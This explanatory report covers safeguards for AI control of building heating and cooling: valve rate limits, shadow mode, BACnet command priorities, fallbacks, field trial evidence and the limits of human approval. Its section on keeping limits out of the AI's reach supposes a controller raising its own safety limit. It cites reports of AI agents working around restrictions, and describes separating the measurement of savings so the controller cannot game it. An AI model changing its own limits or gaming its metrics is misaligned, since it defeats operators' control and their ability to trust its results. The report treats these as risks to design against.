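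The hotel system also limits how fast a valve can move. Each new command can differ from the last executed one by at most 10 percentage points, so going from fully open to closed takes at least ten cycles, or 50 minutes. A further rule holds commands for three cycles and ignores changes below 2%. These limits make a sudden mistake gradual and give the monitoring time to respond, but a controller that is steadily wrong will still close the valve if nobody responds within the hour. The limits also delay good decisions. When a wedding party fills a cool ballroom and the valve needs to go from 20% to 80%, the change takes at least half an hour.

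### Monitoring and shadow mode

Monitoring can catch what the earlier safeguards missed, if it leads to action. In the hotel system, it determines whether the AI controls a unit. Each unit starts in shadow mode, in which the software records the AI's decisions without carrying them out. The unit can become active after at least five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40%, or when an operator promotes it. If the measured rate reaches 60%, the unit automatically returns to shadow mode. Only a separate program communicates with the BMS, and it sends commands only to units that a register lists as live.

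These thresholds look generous, since a unit could break its limits in half of all cycles and stay under AI control. In a simulation of one unit, comfort violations were at 57% before the AI reduced them, which may explain why the designers didn't set a stricter standard. Five hours is also short, because if the period starts at midnight, the AI can qualify without having encountered a hot afternoon.

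The controller has not yet moved a valve. Since 19 September 2026 it has run in shadow mode on 104 units at one hotel, and Ali and colleagues have not yet established how it would affect comfort or energy use in a real building. Shadow mode has still helped to expose problems. The fans of some small cooling units were off in 23% of cycles, although the training data had treated them as always on, and a broken energy meter would have made it impossible to calculate savings. In separate tests, the team found that 78 of the 104 units showed as active while the software was withholding their commands. That error was harmless, but a unit that showed as being in shadow mode while it moved a valve could cause harm.

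Shadow mode records the AI's decisions without carrying them out, so it can't show how the rooms would respond or whether the fallback would take over in time. Ali and colleagues plan to test this in a pilot that alternates days between the AI and the existing controls, as in the chiller trials.

### Which command wins

An operator's override works only if the equipment follows the operator's command while the AI keeps sending its own. Many buildings handle this with BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment. Each output, such as a fan's speed, has 16 command slots, ranked from 1 (highest priority) to 16 (lowest). The equipment follows the highest-priority slot that is filled. If all the slots are empty, it uses a stored default, as the OPC Foundation's *3.2 Terms used from BACnet standard* explains. The following ranking combines the priorities BrainBox AI uses with the example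 in *Priority controller*, a guide from the control equipment maker Beckhoff.

| Priority | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Life safety, such as an emergency shutdown |
| 5 | Critical equipment, such as frost protection |
| 8 | An operator at a workstation |
| 9 | BrainBox AI |
| 15 | The ordinary control program |

Suppose the control program sets a fan to 60% at priority 15 and the AI sets it to 40% at priority 9. The fan runs at 40%. A technician then enters 0% at priority 8, and the fan stops. It stays off even if the AI keeps writing 40%. When the technician clears the priority 8 entry, the fan immediately returns to 40%, so anyone working on the fan should also disconnect its power.

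The priority numbers are partly a matter of convention. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) also puts operator overrides at 8, but it uses 7 for a delay on heavy equipment, while Beckhoff uses 7 for commands from a person at the control cabinet. Beckhoff's defaults can also be changed. An installer who connects products from several manufacturers therefore has to check what each number means, and should test that a person's command overrides the AI's.

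Some settings do not rank commands by priority. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that outputs always support priorities, but each manufacturer decides whether stored values, which often include setpoints, support them too. Without priorities, the most recent command takes effect. If a caretaker set a room to 22 °C, the AI could change it back to 20 °C within five minutes, and could do so every time, so the caretaker's override would not work in practice.

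### Fallbacks and overrides that fail

The same ranking can block the fallback when communication fails, because a command normally stays in its slot until something clears it. Suppose a cloud-based AI writes a weekend heating setpoint of 16 °C at priority 9 on Friday evening, and the internet connection then fails. At 7 am on Monday, the rule-based controller works as intended and writes 21 °C at priority 15. The offices stay at 16 °C because the AI's command is still in place and outranks the new one.

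A timer can prevent this. Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024) describes a feature that returns equipment to its normal occupied mode if the building's automation system hasn't written to it for 15 minutes, by default. Commands from an AI could expire in the same way after three missed five-minute cycles. But someone has to enable the feature, and it detects only missing messages. If the cloud service crashes and a device in the building keeps resending the last command, the timer never runs out. A time stamp that only the AI can renew would fix that. Running the AI inside the building, as the hotel system does, removes the dependence on the internet but not on the local network.

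In the chiller trials, the rule-based controller was in control by default, and the AI took over only when an operator flipped a switch. The AI lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, and Google's team or Trane could also switch it off. Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. BrainBox AI's system resumes control automatically once the temperature has stabilised. That saves someone a visit, but the same fault could recur every night. A sensible compromise would be to let the AI resume control automatically once, and to require a person to restore it after a second failure.

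The chiller trials alternated controllers every day, so each plant returned to rule-based control dozens of times in three months. Few fallbacks are used that often. A fallback unused since installation may contain outdated schedules or settings for a previous chiller, or rely on a pump that no longer starts.

Microsoft had a failure of this kind at an Australian data centre in 2023. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* doesn't report any AI control of the cooling, and the fallbacks that failed were conventional. Two data halls had five chillers running and two on standby. A dip in the power supply stopped all five, and only one of the standby chillers worked. The five didn't restart automatically because their pumps never received the signal to run. The three people on site followed the documented emergency procedure, but it was too slow for so many chillers,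 and the water became too warm for a manual restart. The staff had to shut down servers to cool the water, and customers including an airline and a bank lost service.

Each of these backups might have passed a test by itself, but they failed together because one event disabled several of them and the delay then disabled the last. The temperature threshold that prevented a manual restart presumably had a purpose, but nobody seems to have checked whether it was compatible with the emergency plan. An owner can learn more about a fallback by disconnecting the AI and the internet on a warm afternoon, with staff standing by, than by reading its specification.

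Microsoft also had an override that too few people could use, and it raised the night team from three to seven while it investigated. An ordinary office usually has nobody there to use one at 2 am. Approval differs from an override mainly because it guarantees that someone is at the screen when each command goes out. An override helps only if a person finds out about the problem, can reach the controls and knows what to do. If the only off switch is in the vendor's web portal, an internet failure makes it unavailable when the AI may also be misbehaving. The building needs a labelled switch in the plant room that works without a network, and alarms that go to a named person who is on duty. Where nobody can arrive before the harm becomes serious, the owner shouldn't count the override as a safeguard, and the automatic fallback has to be good enough on its own.

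### Keeping the limits out of the AI's reach

None of these safeguards is reliable if the AI can change it. Suppose the 8 °C water limit is a value in the BMS that the AI has permission to change. A controller that searches thoroughly for ways to minimise energy use could raise the limit to 9 °C simply because this would save energy.

The chiller controller couldn't do this, because it could change only 12 settings and the limits weren't among them. A language-model agent with a general tool for writing to the BMS has far more freedom. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents sometimes worked around restrictions. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to exceed 8 °C is therefore a weak safeguard, since it works only if the agent complies.

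The newer version of Ali and colleagues' hotel controller retrains every night, but training can't change the limit on valve movement or the rules for promotion and demotion, so the same restrictions apply to each new model. Ali and colleagues also prevent the controller from influencing how its energy savings are measured. The model that will estimate the savings uses no signals from the controller, so the controller can improve its score only by saving energy.

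BACnet's priorities don't separate the AI from its limits. As Chipkin notes, any device on the network can write to another device's writable settings, so an AI that normally uses priority 9 could, after a bug or a break-in, send a command at priority 1, the highest. The owner can put a small gateway between the AI and the equipment that forwards only commands for permitted settings, within permitted values and at priority 9. Neither the AI's login nor the vendor's automatic updates should have access to the gateway's configuration, or one faulty update could change both the controller and its limits.

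For the few failures that could do serious damage, hardware can enforce the limit instead of software. A low-temperature switch wired into a fan's circuit can stop the fan before a heating coil freezes, whatever the AI, the gateway or the BMS has commanded. The switch can also fail, but a technician can test it in a few minutes by chilling its sensor.

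## What trials in real buildings have shown

Trials in real buildings should give the best evidence of how often the AI chooses badly, which partly determines how much a building relies on its safeguards. Few such trials exist. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found 2,892 papers on these methods for heating and cooling, but only about 4% reported tests in real buildings. Researchers ran most of those tests to measure savings, so the evidence on safety comes mainly from things that went wrong during the tests.

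### A month of each method in one house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both methods for about a month each in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The 1920s house has a heat pump and electric backup heaters, which use much more electricity than the heat pump to produce the same heat. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C otherwise. Every hour, the controller planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a new setpoint.

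Both controllers used the same simple physical model of the house. For MPC, engineers fitted the model to old data and didn't update it afterward. The RL controller began by imitating how the house had previously been heated, then revised its model and priorities every night.

To compare days with different weather, the researchers fitted a line to each controller's daily electricity use:

$$E = b \, (9.8 - T_{out})$$

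Here $E$ is the electricity used in kilowatt-hours, $T_{out}$ is the average outdoor temperature and $b$ is the extra electricity used for each degree colder it is outside. The value of $b$ was 5.25 under the ordinary thermostat, 4.29 under MPC and 4.14 under RL. On a day that averages 0 °C, the three would use about 51, 42 and 41 kilowatt-hours respectively. The estimated saving was 18.1% for MPC (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%) and 20.9% for RL (2.6 to 38.3%).

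Both intervals lie above zero, so each controller probably saved energy in this house. But the data are compatible with a saving of either 5% or 30%, which would lead an owner to very different decisions. The trial also doesn't show which method is better, because although RL saved 2.8 percentage points more, the interval for the difference runs from 25 points in RL's favour to 20 points in MPC's.

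These intervals understate the uncertainty. MPC and RL each had only 23 usable days. MPC ran in early 2023 and RL in early 2025, while the ordinary thermostat's 65 days all came from the same winter as MPC's. If the household changed its habits between the two winters, the RL controller's result would include the effect of that change. The intervals also describe only one house, so they give no range for other houses.

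Some of the savings came from keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C under the thermostat, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL, while the occupants preferred 19.5 °C on average. When Mulayim and colleagues removed this effect by comparing days with the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL. More than half of RL's apparent saving therefore seems to have come from lower indoor temperatures, which a lower thermostat setting could also achieve.

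The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times under RL control. The first report came on the second day, when the controller let the house get cold because it had not yet learned to give comfort more weight. The other two came three weeks into the trial, on 13 and 15 February. Both times the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that hour.

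Separate software stopped both controllers from choosing a setpoint below 17 °C. This limit was meant to prevent dangerous cold, and Mulayim and colleagues report that the house never reached unsafe temperatures. It couldn't prevent the complaints, because people were already uncomfortable one degree above it. An owner who also wants to protect comfort needs a second, tighter limit or an easy way for occupants to object.

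### Saving energy with a wrong model

The RL controller's nightly learning had problems that aren't visible in the energy results. Its estimate of how much sunshine warms the house drifted below zero, so the model treated sunlight as cooling the house. Most of its other estimates were still changing when the month ended, and Mulayim and colleagues couldn't explain why the weight on heat-pump electricity had dropped to zero.

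They suggest two causes. First, the controller made no deliberate experiments, so its data contained little information about how the house responds. The training data had the same weakness because the setpoint had hardly varied, which was also a problem in the chiller trials. Second, the controller planned how much power the heat pump should use but could only send the thermostat a temperature, rounded to the nearest half degree. The thermostat also measured the temperature in a different place from the controller's sensor. It often stopped the heating earlier than planned, and the controller then learned from results that its plan hadn't produced.

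The controller still saved energy, probably because the physical structure of the model kept its decisions sensible even with some wrong numbers in it. That is reassuring about this design, but it also means that energy savings are weak evidence that a controller's model of the building is accurate. A model in which sunshine cools the rooms could lead the controller to overheat them on a bright day, and a month of Indiana winter was a limited test of that risk.

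An engineer found the sunlight error by looking at the estimates, but engineers' time is expensive. Mulayim and colleagues guess that setting up another house would take nine days of engineering for MPC and six for RL. A single day could cost more than 1,000 dollars, as much as a typical home would save in several years. Companies that want to sell such controllers to households will therefore have to automate the set-up, and the person most likely to notice a mistake may no longer be involved.

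### How far to trust the reported savings

Reported savings are often higher than in Indiana. *From theory to practice* (Saloux, Candanedo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed field tests of MPC and found average savings of 25% for both electricity and energy costs. The tests lasted 41 days on average.

Khabbazi and colleagues examined 104 papers with 206 tests and judged that 71% of the trials measured savings with methods that could give unreliable results. They recommend that a trial last at least a week and ideally a month, compare the new controller with measurements from the same building instead of a simulation, and either cover the whole building or account for heat that flows between rooms. In the trials they considered reliable, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

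These averages give longer tests more weight. If a three-day test saves 50% and a 60-day test saves 10%, the simple average is 30%, but the weighted one is

$$\frac{3 \times 50 + 60 \times 10}{3 + 60} \approx 12\%$$

That seems the right choice, since a few lucky days can skew the result of a short test. But it can't correct for trials that went badly and were never published. The review also isn't independent of the Indiana study, because three people worked on both. Still, 13% is a more useful starting point for an office owner than 25%, though it excludes the cost of installing and maintaining the system. Only 13 of the 104 papers discuss that cost.

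### Heat from the room next door

A trial can overstate energy savings if it meters only the room the AI controls. Suppose the AI lets one office room cool by 1 °C. The room now loses less heat to the outdoors, but it also draws heat through the inside walls from neighbouring rooms. The room's meter doesn't record the extra energy the neighbours' heaters use to replace that heat.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, work through a building with two zones. The AI's zone loses 45 watts to the outdoors for each degree of temperature difference, and exchanges 90 watts per degree with the other zone, because the inside walls have less insulation than the outside ones. Cooling the AI's zone by 1 °C reduces its heating by

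$$45 + 90 = 135 \text{ watts}$$

but the other zone needs 90 watts more, so the building saves only 45. The reported saving is three times the true one. A simulation of five very cold days gave almost the same ratio:

| Heating cost over five days | Usual control | Advanced control of zone 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Zone 2 | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

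A team that metered only zone 1 would report a saving of 18%, while the building's bill fell by 1.5%. The error is larger when the controlled room has less outside wall. Khabbazi and Kircher show that if the room has no outside wall, none of the reported saving is real.

This could affect a lot of published work. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the 2025 review, 46 describe trials that controlled only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent rooms. The result assumes that supplying a unit of heat costs the same under both controllers, so it doesn't apply to savings from running the equipment more efficiently, as in the chiller trials. Khabbazi and Kircher also haven't yet checked their correction in a real building.

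A trial with sensors only in the AI's room can also miss discomfort next door. On the coldest day of the year, the neighbouring room's heater may already be at full power, and the room then gets colder without the trial recording it.

### When the command doesn't arrive

*Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024) reports that most control failures in a longer commercial trial came from communication problems with the application programming interface (API), the link through which one program sends commands to another, rather than from the control algorithms. This finding matters more for safety than the energy savings. The trial ran three controllers for more than five months in a real building used as a testbed. The best, a predictive controller that planned from data, cut energy use by more than 50%. RL cut it by 48%, and a third method,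 which trains a controller in advance on a model of the building, cut it by 30.6%. These savings are far above the 13% average, so other buildings will probably save less.

In the Indiana house, too, failures of outside services or the measuring system interrupted the RL controller. Five interruptions stopped it for a total of about seven days in a month, and each took between half a day and two days of work to resolve.

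Approval by a person would have done little about this, because an operator who approves a setpoint doesn't know whether the equipment received it. A lost command can also mislead a controller that learns, as can a local check that changes a command without reporting it. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the result for training. The same check could raise an alarm or start the fallback after a few failed attempts.

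Five interruptions in a month also suggest that a fallback may be needed often. Losing the AI for a day is a nuisance in a house with an ordinary thermostat, but it could lead to a serious failure in a building whose fallback has been neglected.

### A language model in a real office

Language models have a much shorter field record. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* covers 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. The reviewers found four papers on pilots in real buildings, which described three separate deployments, and none on sustained use. No study met their standard for industry readiness, which required a record of sustained or repeated operation under human oversight. They classed three studies as near-term and the other 63 as research only.

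Control was the weakest area. Of 15 studies on it, 12 used only simulation. Another paper called its work on a hospital's chillers a field study, but the reviewers found that the test ran in a simulation calibrated to the plant. No study let a language model make safety-critical decisions without human approval.

A single reviewer did the classification. The review records what researchers had tested by early 2026, and the models they used most often were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models may do much better, but these studies don't show whether they do.

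Two of the three near-term papers concern the same trial, and the third describes a system that extracts data from building documents but doesn't control anything. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used GPT-4 to choose temperatures in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, Japan, during the winter of 2024. The office had seven heating and cooling units and about 19 people on an average day. Sawada and Mizuno work for Mitsubishi Electric, which sells heating and cooling equipment.

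Every two hours during the working day, the system sent the model the room temperatures, current setpoints, weather, estimated power use and office workers' comfort votes, which ranged from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). The model could switch a unit off or choose a setpoint between 18 and 26 °C. The system queried the model ten times and used the most common answer. Human operators double-checked the temperatures, so the trial can't show how the model would have performed alone.

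The researchers repeated their questions because GPT-4's answers had been unreliable in a preliminary test. They described four imaginary rooms and asked the model to cool them to 22 °C. It assigned more cooling to a room at 19 °C, which was already too cold, than to one at 23 °C. Only about 30% of the attempts ranked the rooms consistently.

In the office, the model cut electricity use by 47.9% compared with ordinary control, and comfort votes improved by about 26%. A second version, which also received a description of a floor plan showing where people were sitting, improved comfort by about as much but saved only 35.0%. The first version may have saved more partly because it sometimes switched off the heating where people were working. If nobody voted, it had no information that anyone was there. A facilities manager would see the people at their desks, but an occupancy sensor would also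 detect them and costs far less than the manager's time.

The comparison also favored the AI because ordinary control held a constant 23 °C. A fixed rule that lowered the setpoint to 21 °C and turned off units in empty areas might have achieved much of the saving. The two test periods also had only 30 weekdays in total, split among three kinds of control.

*Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think so. The researchers simulated a week of summer cooling in an Indiana house with two simple controllers that need at most two rough estimates about the building. When electricity had a constant price, both did about as well as an ideal controller with perfect forecasts. When the price varied through the day, the better of the two achieved 86.6% of the ideal controller's saving. The simulations covered only one house,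 and the researchers say real tests are still needed. They also point out that such a controller could produce a schedule once a day for an operator to screen. That would make human approval practical, and the operator could understand what they were approving.

### How little a clean month proves

Trials are good at revealing problems that happen every week. If the controller in the earlier example, which makes 288 decisions a day, made one harmful decision in 1,000, it would make about nine a month. A 30-day trial should expose that rate, provided someone can recognise a harmful decision. Failures that could injure someone or wreck a building should be much rarer, so a month of good results is very weak evidence that they won't happen.

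Let $p$ now be the chance of a serious failure on any one day, and suppose that the days are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ days without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a trial runs for n days without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the daily failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 30 days without a serious failure, the upper bound is 3/30, or one serious failure every ten days.

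| Days without a serious failure | Upper bound per day | Failures the record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 23 (usable days per controller in Indiana) | 13% | One every 8 days |
| 30 | 10% | One every 10 days |
| 41 (average MPC trial) | 7.3% | One every 2 weeks |
| 1,095 (3 years) | 0.27% | One a year |
| 10,950 (30 years) | 0.027% | One every 10 years |

The bound of one freeze every eight days is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Nobody thinks the Indiana house was likely to freeze that often, but that confidence comes from the 17 °C floor, the thermostat and the physics of houses, and very little of it comes from the trial. A controller that caused one serious failure a year on average would still have a 92% chance of getting through a 30-day trial without one.

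Counting decisions instead of days gives the same bound. Thirty days at 288 decisions a day is 8,640 decisions, so the bound becomes one failure in 2,880 decisions, which is still one every ten days.

Testing in more buildings helps only up to a point. A vendor that ran its controller in 365 buildings for 30 days would collect 10,950 building-days, as many as one building produces in 30 years. But if all 365 ran the same software through the same mild April, the results wouldn't be independent, and a fault that appears only in a heat wave wouldn't show up in any of them. The two chiller trials also missed midsummer, and the hotel controller has run only in shadow mode, so its decisions haven't yet affected the building.

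Vendors may already have records long enough to be informative. Vigilent's claim that its product has never caused an outage would be stronger evidence than any of these trials if the company published how many site-days the claim covers, what it counts as an outage, and how often the safeguards intervened. Until someone publishes figures like these, owners will learn more about rare failures from deliberate tests, such as disconnecting the AI, than from a month without problems. However, such tests can't show how often the faults will happen.

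## Whether a person who checks each decision makes it safer

A short trial can't rule out rare failures, so an owner may want a person to approve every change. The protection this adds depends on the share $f$ of harmful decisions that the approver catches. The value used in the earlier examples, one half, was an assumption.

### 288 approvals a day

An AI that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the work takes 2.4 hours a day for one plant and 24 hours for ten. Ten plants would need more than four people working 40-hour weeks on nothing else. Ten requests would arrive every five minutes and take five minutes to clear, so after a single phone call the approver would have to leave plants on old settings or start approving faster. Even one plant would need 96 approvals between 10 pm and 6 am.

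Thirty seconds also isn't long enough for much of a check. The AI in the two chiller trials chose 12 settings at a time, so an operator would have 2.5 seconds for each setting and no time to look at the 50 measurements they were based on. If the operator spent five minutes on each decision, a single plant would need someone at the screen 24 hours a day.

Approvers also reject harmless decisions. Suppose that one decision in 1,000 is harmful, and that the approver catches half of those but also rejects 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 decisions, or about a year's worth, the approver stops 50 harmful decisions and 999 harmless ones. Only about one rejection in 21 is correct, and an approver who notices this will probably start rejecting less. If only one decision in 100,000 is harmful, the approver sees about one harmful decision a year.

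### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) explains why people do this kind of work badly. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the controller and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes both jobs harder.

According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information that rarely changes. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In the same way, they may well press an "approve" button without noticing what they're approving.

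The operator also can't judge most of what the controller does. The owner installed it because it weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator can only check whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". At a chiller plant, an operator can see that a request for water at 14 °C is wrong, but probably not whether 8 °C is better than 7.5 °C. An automatic limit would also stop the 14 °C request, at any hour.

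Taking over is hard partly because skills fade without use. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to wait to see the result. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. A technician who gets a call about a failing chiller hasn't had that time, and the chiller is probably behaving in an unfamiliar way. Bainbridge also reports a concern that supervisors at the time relied on skills from years of manual work, which the next generation wouldn't have.

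A good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling coil slowly clogs, the AI can send it colder water and keep the rooms at 21 °C until the chiller can't make the water any colder. For this reason, Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously and warns against graceful degradation, which NIST's concept note counts as a virtue. The two positions are compatible if the system raises an alert as soon as it starts to compensate.

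*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies and presents no new data. Many of its examples require faster reactions than controlling an office's climate does, and it is mainly about people who watch a controller, whereas an approver has to respond to every request. But Bainbridge mentions one study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

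### Experiments on automation bias

Some experiments have measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

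| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If plant operators caught bad setpoints at the rates in the last column, $f$ would be between about 0.2 and 0.46. With the same illustrative costs as before, and limits that already stop 90% of harmful decisions, having the most experienced group approve decisions would save money only if a harmful decision caused more than about 7,300 dollars in damage. For the least experienced group, the threshold would be about 16,800 dollars.

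Those rates are only a rough guide. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to medical practice. Three in ten of its suggestions were wrong, and a building owner would soon switch off a controller that made so many mistakes. Rarer mistakes are probably harder to catch. The radiologists also had to rate every image themselves, which takes more thought than clicking a button to approve a decision.

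Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), where nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Of the scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

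People can also trust a machine too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

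The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The generic AI still influenced them. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. An approver who behaved like this would reject many good setpoints and still approve some bad ones.

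None of these people ran a plant. A plant operator has a big advantage because they can see from the water temperature within minutes whether a decision was a mistake, and can often reverse it. But an operator would have to check 288 requests every day, whereas the radiologists rated only 50 images.

The type of task may also matter. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion mostly in prediction. The diagnosis research it cites includes studies of cockpits and of fault management in a thermal-hydraulic system, which is more like a chiller plant than a mammogram is. Approving a setpoint is largely a prediction about the next few hours, so operators might be too quick to reject settings that look odd, like the ones Google's AI chose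 during the tornado watch. Deciding whether a sensor has failed is a diagnosis, so they might accept the AI's answer too easily. This is an inference from other fields, and a study of building operators could prove it wrong.

### When people can object but don't

An approver who spots a bad setpoint also has to be able to stop it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and co-authors. Applied to a cooling plant, they are:

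- The operator has the means to intervene. A rejected command doesn't reach the equipment, and an override stays in place.
- The operator has the information to judge the decision. The screen should show the result the AI expects, how confident it is, and at least one reading that the AI doesn't use.
- The operator has the authority to refuse, without needing a manager's permission or fearing blame if the energy bill goes up.
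- The operator has fitting intentions, meaning a real commitment to preventing harm. A bonus that depends only on energy savings works against this, much as targets for the number of debt notices did among Robodebt's staff.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support each person got. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and the system's output was hard to check against the person in front of them. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

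*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why advisers so rarely objected. The advisers were critical of the algorithm, so they weren't simply trusting it. They were reluctant to overrule it partly because of the policy and how their offices were run, and some quietly worked around its results without correcting them. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, adds professional and technological factors.

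The same thing could easily happen in an office building. A caretaker who distrusts the AI but doesn't want an argument might approve every setpoint and hand out fan heaters to anyone who complains. The log would show 100% approval, and the owner might take that as proof the AI works well. The EDPS gives a similar warning about a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean that the tool was good or that the officers had stopped using their own judgement.

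Approval also affects who gets the blame. The EDPS warns against using human overseers as scapegoats when a system fails. If an owner requires approval but gives the operator only 30 seconds and one screen to review each decision, the log will show who approved every mistake, but the approvals may not reduce the number of mistakes.

### What people notice

People can do much better than this under the right conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the US, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A tool showed the staff a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault gave it wrong inputs, so some scores were wrong.

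The staff often made up for the errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 66% of all the cases with that label, and 57% of those that had it by mistake.

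De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff had heard the call, could look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't show how much each of these mattered, or whether staff who had always had the tool would do as well. They also suggest that staff might have found the fault itself if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score, though a neat summary might also have discouraged them from opening the records.

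A technician in a plant room has similar advantages. They can hear a worn pump bearing, see ice on a pipe or smell solvent near an air intake, and the BMS may detect none of these. An approver in a monitoring centre 500 kilometres away sees mostly the same readings as the AI, including any that are wrong. So the agencies led by CISA have a good case for keeping people involved, but that case is stronger for people who know the building and can walk around it than for people who only approve requests.

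Operators also need practice to maintain their skills, and approving setpoints gives them little. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that isn't practical, training them on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

### Other ways to spend the same hours

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users of an AI coding agent approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. A building owner can supervise a climate system in the same way. The table compares five ways to supervise one plant, with assumed working times.

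| Supervision | Can catch | Can't catch | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | A command that looks wrong on the screen | Slow drift, or a fault in the readings on that screen | 16.8 |
| Approving the limits | Every command outside them, day or night | Bad choices within the limits, and hazards nobody foresaw | 0.3 |
| Alarms on exceptions | Trouble that a working sensor can measure | Trouble with no sensor, or with a faulty one | 0.8 |
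| Audits of the log | Drift, repeated waste and limits that are too loose | Harm that happens before the next audit | 1 |
| Practised manual operation | Broken fallbacks and staff who have lost the skill | Bad decisions on an ordinary day | 1 |

The last four together take about three hours a week, compared with almost 17 for approving every action. This estimate assumes four hours each quarter to review the limits and, each week, five alarms at ten minutes each, 20 logged decisions at three minutes each, and an hour of running the plant by hand. Even if these guesses are too low by a factor of three, the combination takes less time than approval, and it covers slow drift and failed fallbacks, which approval mostly misses. It is worse at catching a harmful command that is within the limits and does its damage before an alarm goes off.

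Alarms are the part most likely to fail unnoticed. Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system stops working, and warns that too many flashing lights confuse people. A technician could warm a room sensor by hand once a month and check that the person on duty gets the alarm call.

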